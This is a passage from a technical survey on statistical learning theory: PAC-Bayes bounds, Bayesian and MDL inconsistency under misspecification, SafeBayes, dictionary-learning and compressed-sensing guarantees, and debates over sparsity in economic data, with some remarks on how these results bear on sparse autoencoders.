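Finally, the loss must be bounded, and log loss and squared reconstruction error generally are not. Without this condition, prior weight matters far more. Holland describes a bound by Pierre Alquier and Benjamin Guedj that requires only finite variance. For a Q concentrated on one predictor, it allows a gap of √(V/(nδP(h))), where V is the variance of the loss, averaged under the prior. If a predictor has 1,000 times less prior weight, its allowed gap is about 32 times as large. Holland's own bound again depends on prior weight only logarithmically. It uses a risk estimate that limits the influence of extreme losses, and it assumes that the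 first three moments of the loss are bounded.

### The link to code length

Log loss matters here because it connects PAC-Bayes to the Bayesian mixture. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, consider a version of the bound in which the best Q is the one that minimises

n·r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

With log loss, that Q is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and the minimum is −ln Z, where Z is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the Bayesian mixture assigns to the data. This minimum is the mixture's code length in nats, so choosing the model with the best PAC-Bayes bound of this kind is the same as choosing the one with the shortest mixture code. Even with a wrong prior, the mixture's code is at most −ln P(h) nats longer than the code based on h alone, and the bound divides this excess by n.

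Because the loss is unbounded, Germain and colleagues first give zero prior weight to any parameter with extreme log losses, which is a hard constraint. They then prove a version for losses with sufficiently thin tails. That version includes a constant that does not shrink as n grows, so the bound is more useful for comparing models than for its numerical value.

### A sparsity prior when the truth may be dense

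*Aggregation by exponential weighting, sharp PAC-Bayesian bounds and sparsity* (Dalalyan and Tsybakov, 2008) works out how a wrong sparsity assumption affects prediction error. It studies regression, where the data are n noisy measurements of an unknown function f at fixed points. The method approximates f by a weighted sum of M known functions, where M may be larger than n. The error is the mean squared difference between this sum and f at those points.

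The prior treats the coefficients aⱼ as independent, each with density proportional to (1 + |aⱼ|/τ)^(−4). When τ is small, the density has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall slowly. The method averages over all sets of coefficients instead of selecting one, weighting each set by its prior density and by how well it fits the data.

For Gaussian noise with variance σ² and their smallest permitted smoothing, every coefficient vector a satisfies

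expected error ≤ error of a + (16σ²s/n)·(1 + ln₊[√(nT)·‖a‖₁/(sσ)]) + σ²/n

Here s is the number of nonzero coefficients in a, ‖a‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, T is the sum of the mean squares of the known functions, and ln₊ is the larger of the logarithm and zero. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because it compares the method with the choice of someone who knew f.

The inequality holds even if f is not sparse and no weighted sum of the functions equals f. If a weighted sum of a few functions is close to f, a can be sparse, and the first term accounts for the remaining error. Otherwise, a can have many nonzero coefficients, and the second term grows roughly in proportion to their number.

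The guarantee does not assume sparsity, but its limit on the error can become large as the number of nonzero coefficients grows. With 10,000 measurements, noise variance 1, and 1,000 known functions that each have mean square 1, the limit is about 0.0145s if f is a sum of s of the functions with coefficients of size 1. It is 0.145 for ten functions and 14.5 for all 1,000. Ordinary least squares on all 1,000 functions, if none is a combination of the others, has an expected error of 0.1 however many coefficients are nonzero, so the sparsity guarantee is better only up to s = 6. However, the guarantee is an upper limit, so the real error could be much smaller, and least squares is not an option in the case that interests Dalalyan and Tsybakov most, where there are more functions than measurements.

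The bound also depends on the prior's tails. With their method of proof, the penalty for a large coefficient grows as a power of its size under the Laplace prior behind the L1 penalty, but only logarithmically under the slowly falling prior. A prior can therefore favour zeros strongly without heavily penalising large coefficients that the data support.

Dalalyan and Tsybakov compare their result with oracle inequalities for the Lasso, the usual regression method with an L1 penalty. Those inequalities also limit the error in f, but only under heavy restrictions on how much the known functions may overlap. The inequality above needs no such restriction and holds even if two of the functions are identical, in which case no data could show which one belongs in the sum.

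### Priors learned from part of the data

One way to avoid a bad prior is to learn the prior P from data. Matthias Seeger proposed splitting the sample, using the first part to build P and only the second to evaluate the bound. P still counts as fixed in advance, as the bound requires, because it does not depend on the second part.

Data-dependent priors made PAC-Bayes bounds useful for neural networks. According to Alquier, Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy in 2017 obtained error bounds of 16% to 22% for networks that classify handwritten digits, when the actual error was about 3%. Their prior was centred on the random starting weights, and they tuned its width to the data. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later split the sample and got a bound of 2.79% for a network with a test error of about 2%.

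What the theory contributes in such cases is less clear. If the prior comes from a network trained on the first part of the data, the second part could serve as a test set instead. For a single predictor fixed in advance, 10,000 fresh cases bound the gap between observed and true error at 0.012 for δ = 0.05, without any prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two approaches in 14 published experiments, and the test-set bound was tighter in 13 of them.

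They also calculate that, to certify 1.5% error from 60,000 cases using Catoni's bound with δ = 0.035, a prior must give a weight of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to predictors with less than 1.65% training error. The required weight is small, but a model that guesses each digit at random has a chance below 10⁻⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ of getting training error that low.

Their general theorem shows that, for a wide class of PAC-Bayes bounds including the one above, the best guarantee any Q can achieve depends only on how training loss is distributed under the prior. This matters for interpretability because two priors with the same distribution of training losses have identical best guarantees, even if one favours networks whose internal parts match the truth and the other favours networks with completely different parts.

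### Compressibility in large models

A prior can also give more weight to networks with short descriptions. If P(h) is 2 to the power of minus the description length, a network that compresses to one million bits has a KL of about 693,000 nats, and getting the gap down to 0.1 takes about 35 million independent cases. A network that compresses less than its designer hoped has a longer description and a looser bound. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a prior of this type in 2022 to get tight bounds for deep networks without learning the prior from data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues regard that success as evidence for compression more than for PAC-Bayes, because the prior made the bounds tight.

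Recent research uses sparse activations instead of short weight descriptions. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) builds a proxy for a language model by replacing an internal activation with its SAE reconstruction, which uses at most k latents, and then running the later layers. The loss gap is the expected absolute difference between the losses of the model and its proxy on new text. The model's expected loss is therefore at most the proxy's expected loss plus this gap. The gap will be large if k is too small, and anyone can estimate it on fresh text. A small gap means the reconstruction preserves the information the model uses for prediction, but many different dictionaries might do this.

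Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer of s units, at most k of which are active on any input. They bound the Rademacher complexity of this class, which measures how well its functions can fit random noise and so limits the gap between training and future error. Ignoring logarithms, bounds on the weights and a separate term for the biases, the complexity is at most about √(sk/n) for n training examples. With 1,000 units and k = 10, this bound is a tenth of what it would be if all units could be active. But the limit k must hold on every input in the domain. A network that exceeds it even on rare inputs falls outside the class, and the theorem does not provide a bound that loosens gradually with the number of violations.

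### Rebuilding new activations

The closest results to SAEs concern dictionary learning, which chooses directions that reconstruct data from a sparse or otherwise limited set of coefficients. *K-Dimensional Coding Schemes in Hilbert Spaces* (Maurer and Pontil, 2010) bounds the difference between the average squared reconstruction error on n training vectors and the expected error on a new one, for data from any distribution on vectors of length at most 1. The bound holds for all dictionaries at once and does not assume that sparse features produced the data. If the data are not sparse, the training error will be high, and the theorem implies that the expected error on new data will be high too.

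The bound does not depend on the dimension of the vectors, but it can be very loose. For 1,000 directions, 100 million training vectors and coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most 1, it allows a gap of 1.6 in an error that cannot exceed 1. Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, do better when the dimension d is moderate. They measure unsquared error on vectors of length 1. With p directions and coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most c, the main term of their gap is

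√[dp·ln(4c√n) / (2n)]

For the same 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions, with c = 10, the gap is 0.081. Raising c to 100 increases it only to 0.088, so a badly chosen limit on the coefficients has little effect on how well training error predicts future error, though the limit can still make both errors high. At the scale of a language model, a dictionary of 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, with c = 100, has a gap of about 0.48 even with ten billion independent activations.

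Limiting the number of active directions, as in a TopK SAE, does not limit their coefficients, because nearly parallel directions can have very large coefficients of opposite sign that largely cancel. Vainsencher and colleagues therefore require that the overlaps between any direction and any k − 1 others add up to less than 1. They prove that random dictionaries satisfy this in high enough dimensions. But for 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and k = 32, the 31 largest overlaps with a typical direction add up to about 1.8, so the condition fails. Limiting the sum of the absolute coefficients as well avoids the problem.

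Both papers also assume that each vector is encoded with the best allowed coefficients. An SAE's encoder computes its coefficients (the latents) in a single pass and may not find the best ones, so these theorems do not directly cover the error of a trained SAE, which can be estimated with a held-out test.

Neither bound distinguishes the true dictionary from another that reconstructs equally well, such as a turned set of axes for the rotated Gaussian. Vainsencher and colleagues treat exact recovery of a dictionary as a separate problem with its own conditions.

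## When the model is wrong, and not only the prior

The mixture bound limits total log loss even if every available explanation is false. But when the model is wrong, a short code no longer guarantees correct classifications, small squared errors or the best single explanation.

*Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) gives an example with three classifiers that each predict a yes-or-no label. For each label, one classifier, chosen at random, is right. The other two make the same prediction, and a coin toss decides whether it is right. Each classifier is therefore wrong a third of the time, and the best code based on any one of them takes 0.92 bits per label.

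An equal mixture of the three classifiers gives the correct label a probability of 1 when they all agree, which is half the time, and 1/3 otherwise. Its code length averages 0.79 bits per label, which is shorter than any single classifier achieves. But choosing the mixture's more probable label means following the majority, which is wrong whenever the classifiers disagree. The mixture's error rate is therefore 1/2, higher than that of any single classifier.

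### How the best classifier loses

Grünwald and Langford's main theorem shows that more data need not help. To apply Bayes' rule to a classifier c, they assume that each label differs from c's prediction with some probability θ, which is the same for every input. If c is wrong on a fraction ê of m training examples, the labels then take about mH(ê) bits, where

H(μ) = −μ log μ − (1 − μ) log(1 − μ)

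MDL picks the classifier c that minimizes −log P(c) plus these label bits. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) method picks the most probable classifier, which is nearly equivalent. Full Bayes averages the predictions of all classifiers, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

The theorem compares these methods with one that picks the classifier with the smallest value of

ê + √[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / (2m)]

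This is an Occam bound, a simple relative of the PAC-Bayes bound. The error of the classifier chosen with it converges to the lowest error available, whatever the data distribution. Grünwald and Langford prove that for some priors and data distributions, the errors of Bayes, MAP and MDL all exceed that lowest error by more than 0.05, with a probability that approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

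In the construction for MDL and MAP, each input is an endless string of bits, and classifier j reads bit j. Suppose classifier 0 is wrong 20% of the time. The other classifiers' bits all equal the label on 40% of examples, the easy ones, and are independent coin tosses on the hard 60%, so each of these classifiers is wrong 30% of the time.

With 1,000 examples, classifier 0 takes a few bits to name, and the labels then take about 720 bits. Each of the other classifiers matches all 600 or so hard labels with probability about 2^(−600), so one of the first 2^600 probably does. Naming it takes a little over 600 bits, and the labels then take none, because it is right on the easy examples too. Its total is about 100 bits shorter than classifier 0's, so MDL picks it. In effect, its name encodes the hard labels at one bit each, and on new hard examples it is right only half the time. With more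 data it will make errors, but another classifier further down the list will then fit all the data by luck.

The Occam bound penalises long names more heavily. It is about 0.46 for the lucky classifier and 0.27 for classifier 0, if classifier 0 has a prior weight of 0.1.

If the best classifier has error μ, this construction can make MDL and MAP converge to any error below H(μ)/2. The gap between their error and μ is largest at μ = 0.2, where it approaches 0.16. For full Bayes, Grünwald and Langford modify the construction and prove a gap of up to 0.059, though they suspect that 0.16 is possible there too.

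This failure comes from the false assumption that labels are equally noisy on every input, not from the prior. The best classifier can have a prior weight arbitrarily close to 1, and the theorem holds even if that classifier really is drawn at random from the prior. Nearly all the bits agree on the easy examples, so someone who looked at many bits at once could recognise those examples and read off their labels, but no classifier on the list does this.

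The construction needs a prior with a heavy tail, under which naming classifier k takes little more than log k bits. If it takes d times as many bits, the gap shrinks, but a gap is still possible when μ is small enough. The construction also needs an infinite list. With n classifiers the problem eventually goes away, but it can last until there are about log n examples.

The mixture bound still gives full Bayes some protection. Whenever it misclassifies an example, it has given the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss on that example is at least one bit. Since its total log loss is at most about mH(μ) bits, its long-run average error is at most H(μ). If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, this limit is 8%. If the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 72%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing.

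### Perfect data points that spoil a regression

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found a similar failure in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, about half the points have an x between −1 and 1 and a y that is Gaussian noise around zero. The rest are exactly at (0, 0). The candidate models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all of which assume that the noise has the same variance at every x. The best predictor is the flat line y = 0, which belongs to the simplest model, and the prior gives that model substantial weight.

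As the sample grows, the posterior nevertheless moves to polynomials of increasingly high degree, whose curves swing away from zero. The points at (0, 0) cause this, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen fitted only the noisy points, for which the constant-noise assumption is true, standard Bayes did very well.

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments used 50 or 100 candidate variables, of which only four affected y. With 50 variables, standard Bayes had about three times the lowest achievable squared error, averaged over the first 100 points. Its predicted errors were also smaller than its actual errors. It recovered eventually, but much later with 100 variables than with 50. In control experiments with constant noise, the extra variables did no harm. They infer that with infinitely many variables Bayes would never recover, but they have not proved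 it.

### Hypercompression

In these experiments the Bayesian mixture predicted better, in total log loss, than the best single explanation. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. It can happen because a mixture can take a shape that none of its members has. Each polynomial in the posterior has a small noise variance that is constant in x. The curves nearly coincide at x = 0 and spread out elsewhere, so the mixture's predictive distribution is narrow at x = 0 and wider at other points. The mixture can therefore approximate noise that varies with x, which no single member can do.

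For example, suppose the noisy half of the points has variance 1/20, so the best constant variance for all points is 1/40. If the mixture cuts the standard deviation at x = 0 to a quarter, it saves 2 bits on each point there. Suppose also that its average curve is wrong elsewhere, which adds 1/20 to the squared error of each noisy point. With a predicted variance of 1/40, this error adds 1.44 bits to the code for each of those points. On average, the code is then 0.28 bits shorter per point, even though the overall squared error has doubled.

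If the model and prior are right, hypercompression should almost never occur. When the true explanation is drawn from the prior, the mixture beats it by K nats or more with probability at most e^(−K). In one run, the mixture led the best single explanation by more than 30 nats after about 90 points. Under the assumed model and prior, the probability of such a lead is less than one in ten trillion.

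This failure is therefore detectable from the data, unlike a dictionary at the wrong angle on Gaussian data. One can measure it without knowing the best explanation by comparing the mixture's log loss with the average log loss of explanations drawn from the posterior. If the difference stays large as data accumulate, the posterior has not concentrated, and the model is probably wrong.

Adding every mixture to the model would not fix the problem in the example with three classifiers. The equal mixture would then have the lowest log loss, and it is wrong half the time.

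### Learning more slowly from the data

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy reduces the influence of the data. It raises the likelihood (the probability of the data under each explanation) to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior weight. The resulting generalised posterior is the Gibbs posterior from the previous section, with log loss and t = ηn for n data points.

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. When choosing the single most probable explanation, halving η has the same effect as doubling the penalty −log(prior weight).

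The best η depends on the unknown truth, so the SafeBayes algorithm estimates it from the data. For each η on a list, it goes through the data in order, computes the generalised posterior from the points so far, and records the log loss on the next point, averaged over explanations drawn from that posterior. SafeBayes picks the η with the lowest total. Hypercompression can lower the mixture's own log loss but not this average, because the explanations cannot have a lower expected loss on average than the best one.

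In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and stayed close to the flat line. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many points as when the model was correct, which is reasonable when half the points carry little information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

Two more familiar ways to choose η failed. Picking the η whose mixture has the shortest code tends to give a value near 1, because hypercompression makes standard Bayes look good. Cross-validation with log loss also did badly, though it worked with squared error. The η that SafeBayes chooses depends on the order of the data, and the proof that the method works requires a limit on how much the probabilities under different explanations can differ.

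### How much harm each penalty allows

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, calculate the worst case for every penalty weight. Their rule picks the classifier h, among those with a training error of at most 1/2, that minimises approximately

λ(−log P(h)) + mH(ê)

Here λ multiplies the description length of the whole classifier, so λ = 1 is ordinary MDL and larger values correspond to a smaller η. Let L* be the error of the best classifier. For λ ≤ 1, the highest error that the rule can approach as data accumulate is

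1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ)

A variant of the earlier construction explains the formula. Suppose infinitely many bad classifiers have error L′ and make their mistakes independently given the label. Each fits all m examples with probability (1 − L′)^m, so naming one that does takes about −m log(1 − L′) bits. It beats the best classifier if −λ log(1 − L′) is less than H(L*), that is, if L′ is below the formula's value. Zhu and Srebro prove that no prior or data distribution can do more harm than this.

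For λ > 1, the most harmful classifiers still make some training errors. After simplification, the limiting error q is the solution of

−(λ − 1) log[q^(λ/(λ−1)) + (1 − q)^(λ/(λ−1))] = H(L*)

The two formulas give these worst-case limiting errors:

| Penalty weight λ | L* = 1% | L* = 10% | L* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 27.8% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 16.6% | 26.9% |
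| 10 | 1.3% | 11.0% | 21.2% |

When λ is at least 1, the limiting error is better than guessing whenever L* is below 50%, and it changes continuously with L*. However, no fixed λ guarantees the lowest error, and the ratio of the limiting error to L* grows without bound as L* approaches zero.

To guarantee the lowest error, λ must grow with the number of examples, m, but more slowly than m/log m. For example, λ can be proportional to √m. If λ grows faster than 10m, the penalty can overwhelm the data, and the error can approach 50% even when a perfect classifier is available. If the constant-noise assumption is true, λ = 1 is enough to eventually reach the lowest error on any given problem.

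### What a heavier penalty fixes

Grünwald and Langford agree that nobody is likely to meet their classification problem in practice. The regression problem is more natural, but its perfect points are an extreme choice. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the journal version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, report that the failure persists on a smaller scale when those points are slightly noisy and lie elsewhere. They also cite work by De Heide in which SafeBayes did substantially better than standard Bayes on several real data sets. These results suggest that the problem matters in practice, but they do not show how common it is.

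Another objection is that Bayes worked as intended, since its log loss stayed low throughout. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes is the right choice for someone who cares only about log loss. But *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) argues that when the model is wrong, concentrating on the best single explanation makes predictions poor. A toy example in *PAC^m-Bayes* (Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon, 2022) supports this. The data come from two wide, well-separated Gaussians, but the model is one narrow Gaussian with an unknown mean. With unlimited data, Bayes settles on the best single mean, and its predictions have a KL divergence of 10 bits from the truth, even though a suitable mixture of means would match the truth exactly.

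Which side is right depends on whether the goal is prediction or interpretation. A mixture of many dictionaries may be ideal for predicting activations. But a researcher who wants one dictionary to interpret needs the posterior to concentrate on good ones, and under hypercompression the mixture can predict well even if every dictionary in it is poor.

A smaller η, or a heavier penalty, fixes hypercompression. It also helps with a milder problem that can occur when the model is correct, where the mixture's predictions converge to the truth but the posterior does not concentrate around it. Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*, also describe failures that changing η does not fix. If the prior gives too little weight to explanations near the best one, only a different prior helps. If log loss favours a different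 answer from the one the user needs, the method needs a different loss. For instance, a regression with Gaussian noise estimates the mean of y, but a user who wants to minimise the average absolute error needs the median.

A heavier penalty also cannot correct a preference between explanations that fit equally well. In the earlier example with three directions at 120°, the prior's odds against the true values are 20 to 1 at every η.

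These results also don't justify a heavier L1 penalty in an SAE. Zhu and Srebro's penalty applies once to the whole classifier, so its influence fades with more examples unless λ grows. The SAE's L1 penalty applies to the latents on every input, so its influence doesn't fade. If its strength kept growing with the number of inputs, and the dictionary directions had a fixed length, training would eventually turn every latent off.

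## Sparse and low-rank recovery when the building blocks are known

Suppose the dictionary D is known and correct. An activation x equals Df plus noise, and the task is to find the coefficients f. Compressed sensing studies this problem, treating x as a short list of measurements of a longer signal f. Its theorems bound the error in f itself, so they are closer to identification results than bounds on code length or prediction error are.

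### When the sparsest code is unique

If D has more columns than dimensions, infinitely many coefficient vectors produce the same activation. David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that at most one of them has k or fewer nonzero coefficients if every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent. If two different vectors that sparse produced the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero coefficients and D would map it to zero, so some set of 2k columns would be linearly dependent.

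In the earlier example of three directions at 120°, any two directions are independent, but all three sum to zero. An activation therefore has at most one code with a single nonzero coefficient. If coefficients may be negative, codes with two nonzero coefficients are not unique. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) produce the same activation.

Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, as *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* notes, so no known method is fast in every case. The usual substitute is a linear program that finds the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce x. Donoho and Elad proved that this gives the sparsest code if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the largest overlap between any two unit-length columns. Among 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.1, so the guarantee holds only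 for k up to 5. Codes remain unique up to k = 2,048, however, because any 4,096 of those directions are linearly independent.

### The compressed-sensing guarantee

A less strict condition looks at groups of columns instead of the worst pair. D has the restricted isometry property of order k, with constant δₖ between 0 and 1, if every f with at most k nonzero coefficients satisfies

(1 − δₖ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖f‖²

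Any k columns then behave almost like perpendicular ones. Suppose the noise has length at most ε, and let f̂ be the code with the smallest L1 norm that reproduces x to within ε. In the version that *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) presents, if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, then

‖f̂ − f‖ ≤ C₀·σₖ(f)₁/√k + C₁·ε

Here σₖ(f)₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients outside the k largest, and the constants C₀ and C₁ depend only on δ₂ₖ. The theorem applies to every f, sparse or not. A false sparsity assumption raises the error bound through σₖ(f)₁, which is zero when f is exactly sparse and grows smoothly as the remaining coefficients grow. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, by Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, explains that no method can fundamentally improve on the noise term when the noise is arbitrary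 and of size ε.

A short proof for the noiseless case shows where σₖ comes from. It assumes the null space property instead of restricted isometry. This property holds if there is a constant ρ < 1 such that, for every vector h with Dh = 0 and every set of k positions, the absolute values of h in those positions add up to at most ρ times the sum of the absolute values in all other positions.

Let h = f̂ − f, and let S be the positions of the k largest coefficients of f. Both codes reproduce x, so Dh = 0. Since f̂ has the smallest L1 norm, ‖f + h‖₁ ≤ ‖f‖₁. Splitting both norms into the part on S and the part outside it gives

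‖h outside S‖₁ ≤ ‖h on S‖₁ + 2σₖ(f)₁

By the null space property, the first term on the right is at most ρ times the ℓ₁ norm of h outside S. Rearranging gives a total error ‖h‖₁ of at most 2(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times σₖ(f)₁.

In the 120° example, D maps only multiples of (1, 1, 1) to zero, so ρ = 1/2 for k = 1 and the factor is 6. If the true coefficients are (2, 1, 1), σ₁ is 2 and the bound allows a total error of 12. The L1 method returns (1, 0, 0), with a total error of 3.

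Checking restricted isometry directly is infeasible for a large dictionary. With 1,000 columns and k = 10, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 columns to check. Theorists usually prove the property for random matrices, but the feature directions of a trained network may not behave like random vectors.

### Four signals with 1,000 coefficients

The size of σₖ/√k decides whether the guarantee is worth anything. For k = 10:

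| Coefficients | σ₁₀/√10 | Length of f |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i² for i = 1 to 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| Ten of 1, the rest 0.001 | 0.31 | 3.16 |
| Ten of 1, the rest 0.01 | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| All 0.01 | 3.13 | 0.32 |

The coefficients 1/i² are never zero, but they shrink fast enough for the guarantee to be useful. Knowing the ten largest exactly and setting the rest to zero would still leave an error of 0.017.

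When all the coefficients are 0.01, the guarantee is useless. Returning zero for every coefficient gives an error of only 0.32, about a tenth of the 3.13 in the table, which must still be multiplied by a C₀ larger than 1. Choosing a larger k doesn't solve the problem. Even if C₀ were 1, k would have to be at least 382 for the bound to fall below the all-zero error. The theorem would then require every set of 764 columns to be linearly independent, which takes at least 764 dimensions for 1,000 features and leaves little room for superposition.

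The constants in these bounds also matter. *Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements via Regularized Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2007) proves a bound of the same form for a fast greedy method, but with a factor of 477√(log 2k), which is about 830 for k = 10. With that factor, even for the coefficients 1/i², the bound is 25, while the signal's length is only 1.04.

The failure on dense coefficients is detectable. If the activation has 200 dimensions and no noise, the L1 method will typically return 200 nonzero coefficients, which anyone expecting ten will notice. A method limited to ten nonzero coefficients would instead have a large reconstruction error.

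### Adding a dense part

When ten coefficients are 1 and the rest are 0.01, the small ones contribute only 1% of the squared length of f, but they make the guarantee nearly useless. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao (2015), in *A lava attack on the recovery of sums of dense and sparse*, designed a method for such cases. They describe the same problem in terms of regression, where the columns of D are predictors, its rows are observations, and x is the outcome.

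Their method, lava, writes the coefficients as a sum b + s and minimises

prediction error + λ₂‖b‖² + λ₁‖s‖₁

The squared penalty on b favors many small coefficients, and the L1 penalty on s favors a few large ones. The squared penalty alone gives ridge regression, and the L1 penalty alone gives the Lasso. The elastic net also uses both penalties, but applies them to a single set of coefficients without splitting it into b and s.

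The difference is easiest to see when the method observes each coefficient separately, with noise. With both penalty weights set to 1/2, the estimates are:

| Observed value | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.75 |

Lava shrinks each value by the smaller of the Lasso and ridge amounts. This helps when a few coefficients are large and many are small but nonzero. For example, with one coefficient of 3 and 999 of 0.1, each observed with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the raw observations have a total expected squared error of 10. With the best penalty weights, the Lasso reduces this error to 7.0, ridge to 6.6 and lava to 5.1.

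With ideal weights, lava can never do worse than the Lasso or ridge, because it includes both as special cases. In practice, the weights have to come from the data. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated regressions with 100 observations and 200 predictors, where one predictor had a coefficient of 3 and the others shared a small coefficient. They chose the weights by cross-validation or by estimating the prediction error. Lava matched the Lasso when the shared coefficient was zero, matched ridge when it was large, and beat both in between.

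The method's prediction bound is useful only if ridge regression can predict the dense part well. The method also cannot identify b and s separately, since a coefficient of 3 might be 3 + 0 or 2.9 + 0.1. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore aim only to recover the sum. Even the sum may not be recoverable when there are more coefficients than observations. For 1,000 dense coefficients and 200 random measurements, a lightly penalised ridge regression recovers on average only a fifth of the coefficient vector's squared length, although it reproduces the measurements almost perfectly.

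### Low-rank plus sparse

Two kinds of structure can sometimes be separated if neither can imitate the other. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, consider a matrix M = L + S, where L has low rank and S has few nonzero entries. In a surveillance video with one column per frame, for example, L might be the background and S the people walking past. Their method, principal component pursuit, chooses the L and S that add up to M and minimise

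‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁

The nuclear norm ‖L‖* is the sum of the singular values of L. It is used as a substitute for rank, just as the L1 norm is used as a substitute for the number of nonzero entries.

Under suitable conditions, this recovers both parts exactly, even when S changes a fixed fraction of the entries by arbitrary amounts. L must have low enough rank, and its patterns must spread over many rows and columns. The nonzero entries of S must lie in scattered, essentially random positions. If they all fall in a single column, S has rank one, so it is low-rank too.

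How spread out a low-rank matrix's entries are affects whether the method separates it correctly. For a 100 × 100 matrix, the standard λ is 1/√100, or 0.1. If every entry is 0.01, the matrix has rank one. Assigning it to L adds 1 to the objective and assigning it to S adds 10, so the method correctly puts it in L. A matrix with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere also has rank one, but assigning it to S adds only 0.1, so the method puts it in S. If that entry belonged to the low-rank part, the answer is wrong, but L and S still add up to M exactly, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the mistake.

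Small errors spread across the whole matrix do less damage. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, prove that a version of the method that tolerates such errors recovers L with an error proportional to the size of those errors, even when a fraction of the entries is also badly corrupted. If L is only approximately low-rank, the part that doesn't fit can be treated as noise, so it adds error only in proportion to its size. This guarantee doesn't cover a low-rank part concentrated on a few entries.

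### The bet on sparsity

A well-known argument, which Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman called the "bet on sparsity" in 2001, supports assuming that the truth is sparse when nobody knows whether it is. Tibshirani, quoted in Gelman (2013), says that L1 methods estimate the parameters efficiently if the truth is sparse in some basis, but that no method will recover a dense truth without a large amount of data per parameter. Assuming sparsity therefore helps when the truth is sparse and loses little when the truth could not be recovered anyway.

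The argument for betting on sparsity is strongest when the goal is to estimate the coefficients, and much weaker when the goal is prediction. Ridge regression can predict well from many small coefficients without estimating any of them precisely, so betting on sparsity can reduce predictive accuracy. Gelman asks how the principle should apply in social science, where he thinks no coefficient is exactly zero. The bet also depends on which basis someone picks, which the phrase "in some basis" leaves open. Economists have since tested both points on real data.

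### Are economic data sparse?

*Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2017) estimates from the data how sparse a regression should be. In its prior, each predictor has a nonzero coefficient with probability q, and the nonzero coefficients come from a Gaussian whose width is also estimated. The prior on q is uniform from 0 to 1, as in the code from the section on description length that first sends the number of active latents. The method can find either a few large coefficients or many small ones.

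The first test used simulated data with 200 observations and 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered. The method usually estimated the proportion that mattered roughly correctly, but tended to underestimate it when the predictors explained only 5% of the variation. The Lasso greatly overestimated sparsity when all 100 mattered.

Next they analysed six well-known economic data sets. Only one, on murder rates in US states, clearly favoured a sparse model. There, the method included squared income 65% of the time and seldom used most of the other predictors. For US industrial production, the most probable q was about 0.23, or 30 of 130 predictors, but the data did not show which 30. The data on economic growth in 90 countries favoured using all 60 predictors.

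On held-out data, averaging over models of all sizes predicted better than averaging over models with at most five or ten predictors, except on the murder data. Single small models chosen by the Lasso or several other methods usually predicted even worse. Giannone and colleagues conclude that sparse models often give an "illusion of sparsity", because sparsity is built into them as an assumption.

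Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, reply that the prior favours dense answers. Including a useless predictor with a coefficient near zero fits the data almost as well as leaving it out, so the method often includes it. They reran the analysis on five of the data sets after adding two columns of random numbers to each. These columns should almost never have entered the model. They entered 2% and 4% of the time in the murder data, 56% and 55% in the growth data, and 71% and 48% in the stock return data.

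They also replaced the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution, which makes small nonzero coefficients less likely. In data on court rulings about government seizures of property, the number of predictors included more than half the time fell from 106 to 30, out of 138.

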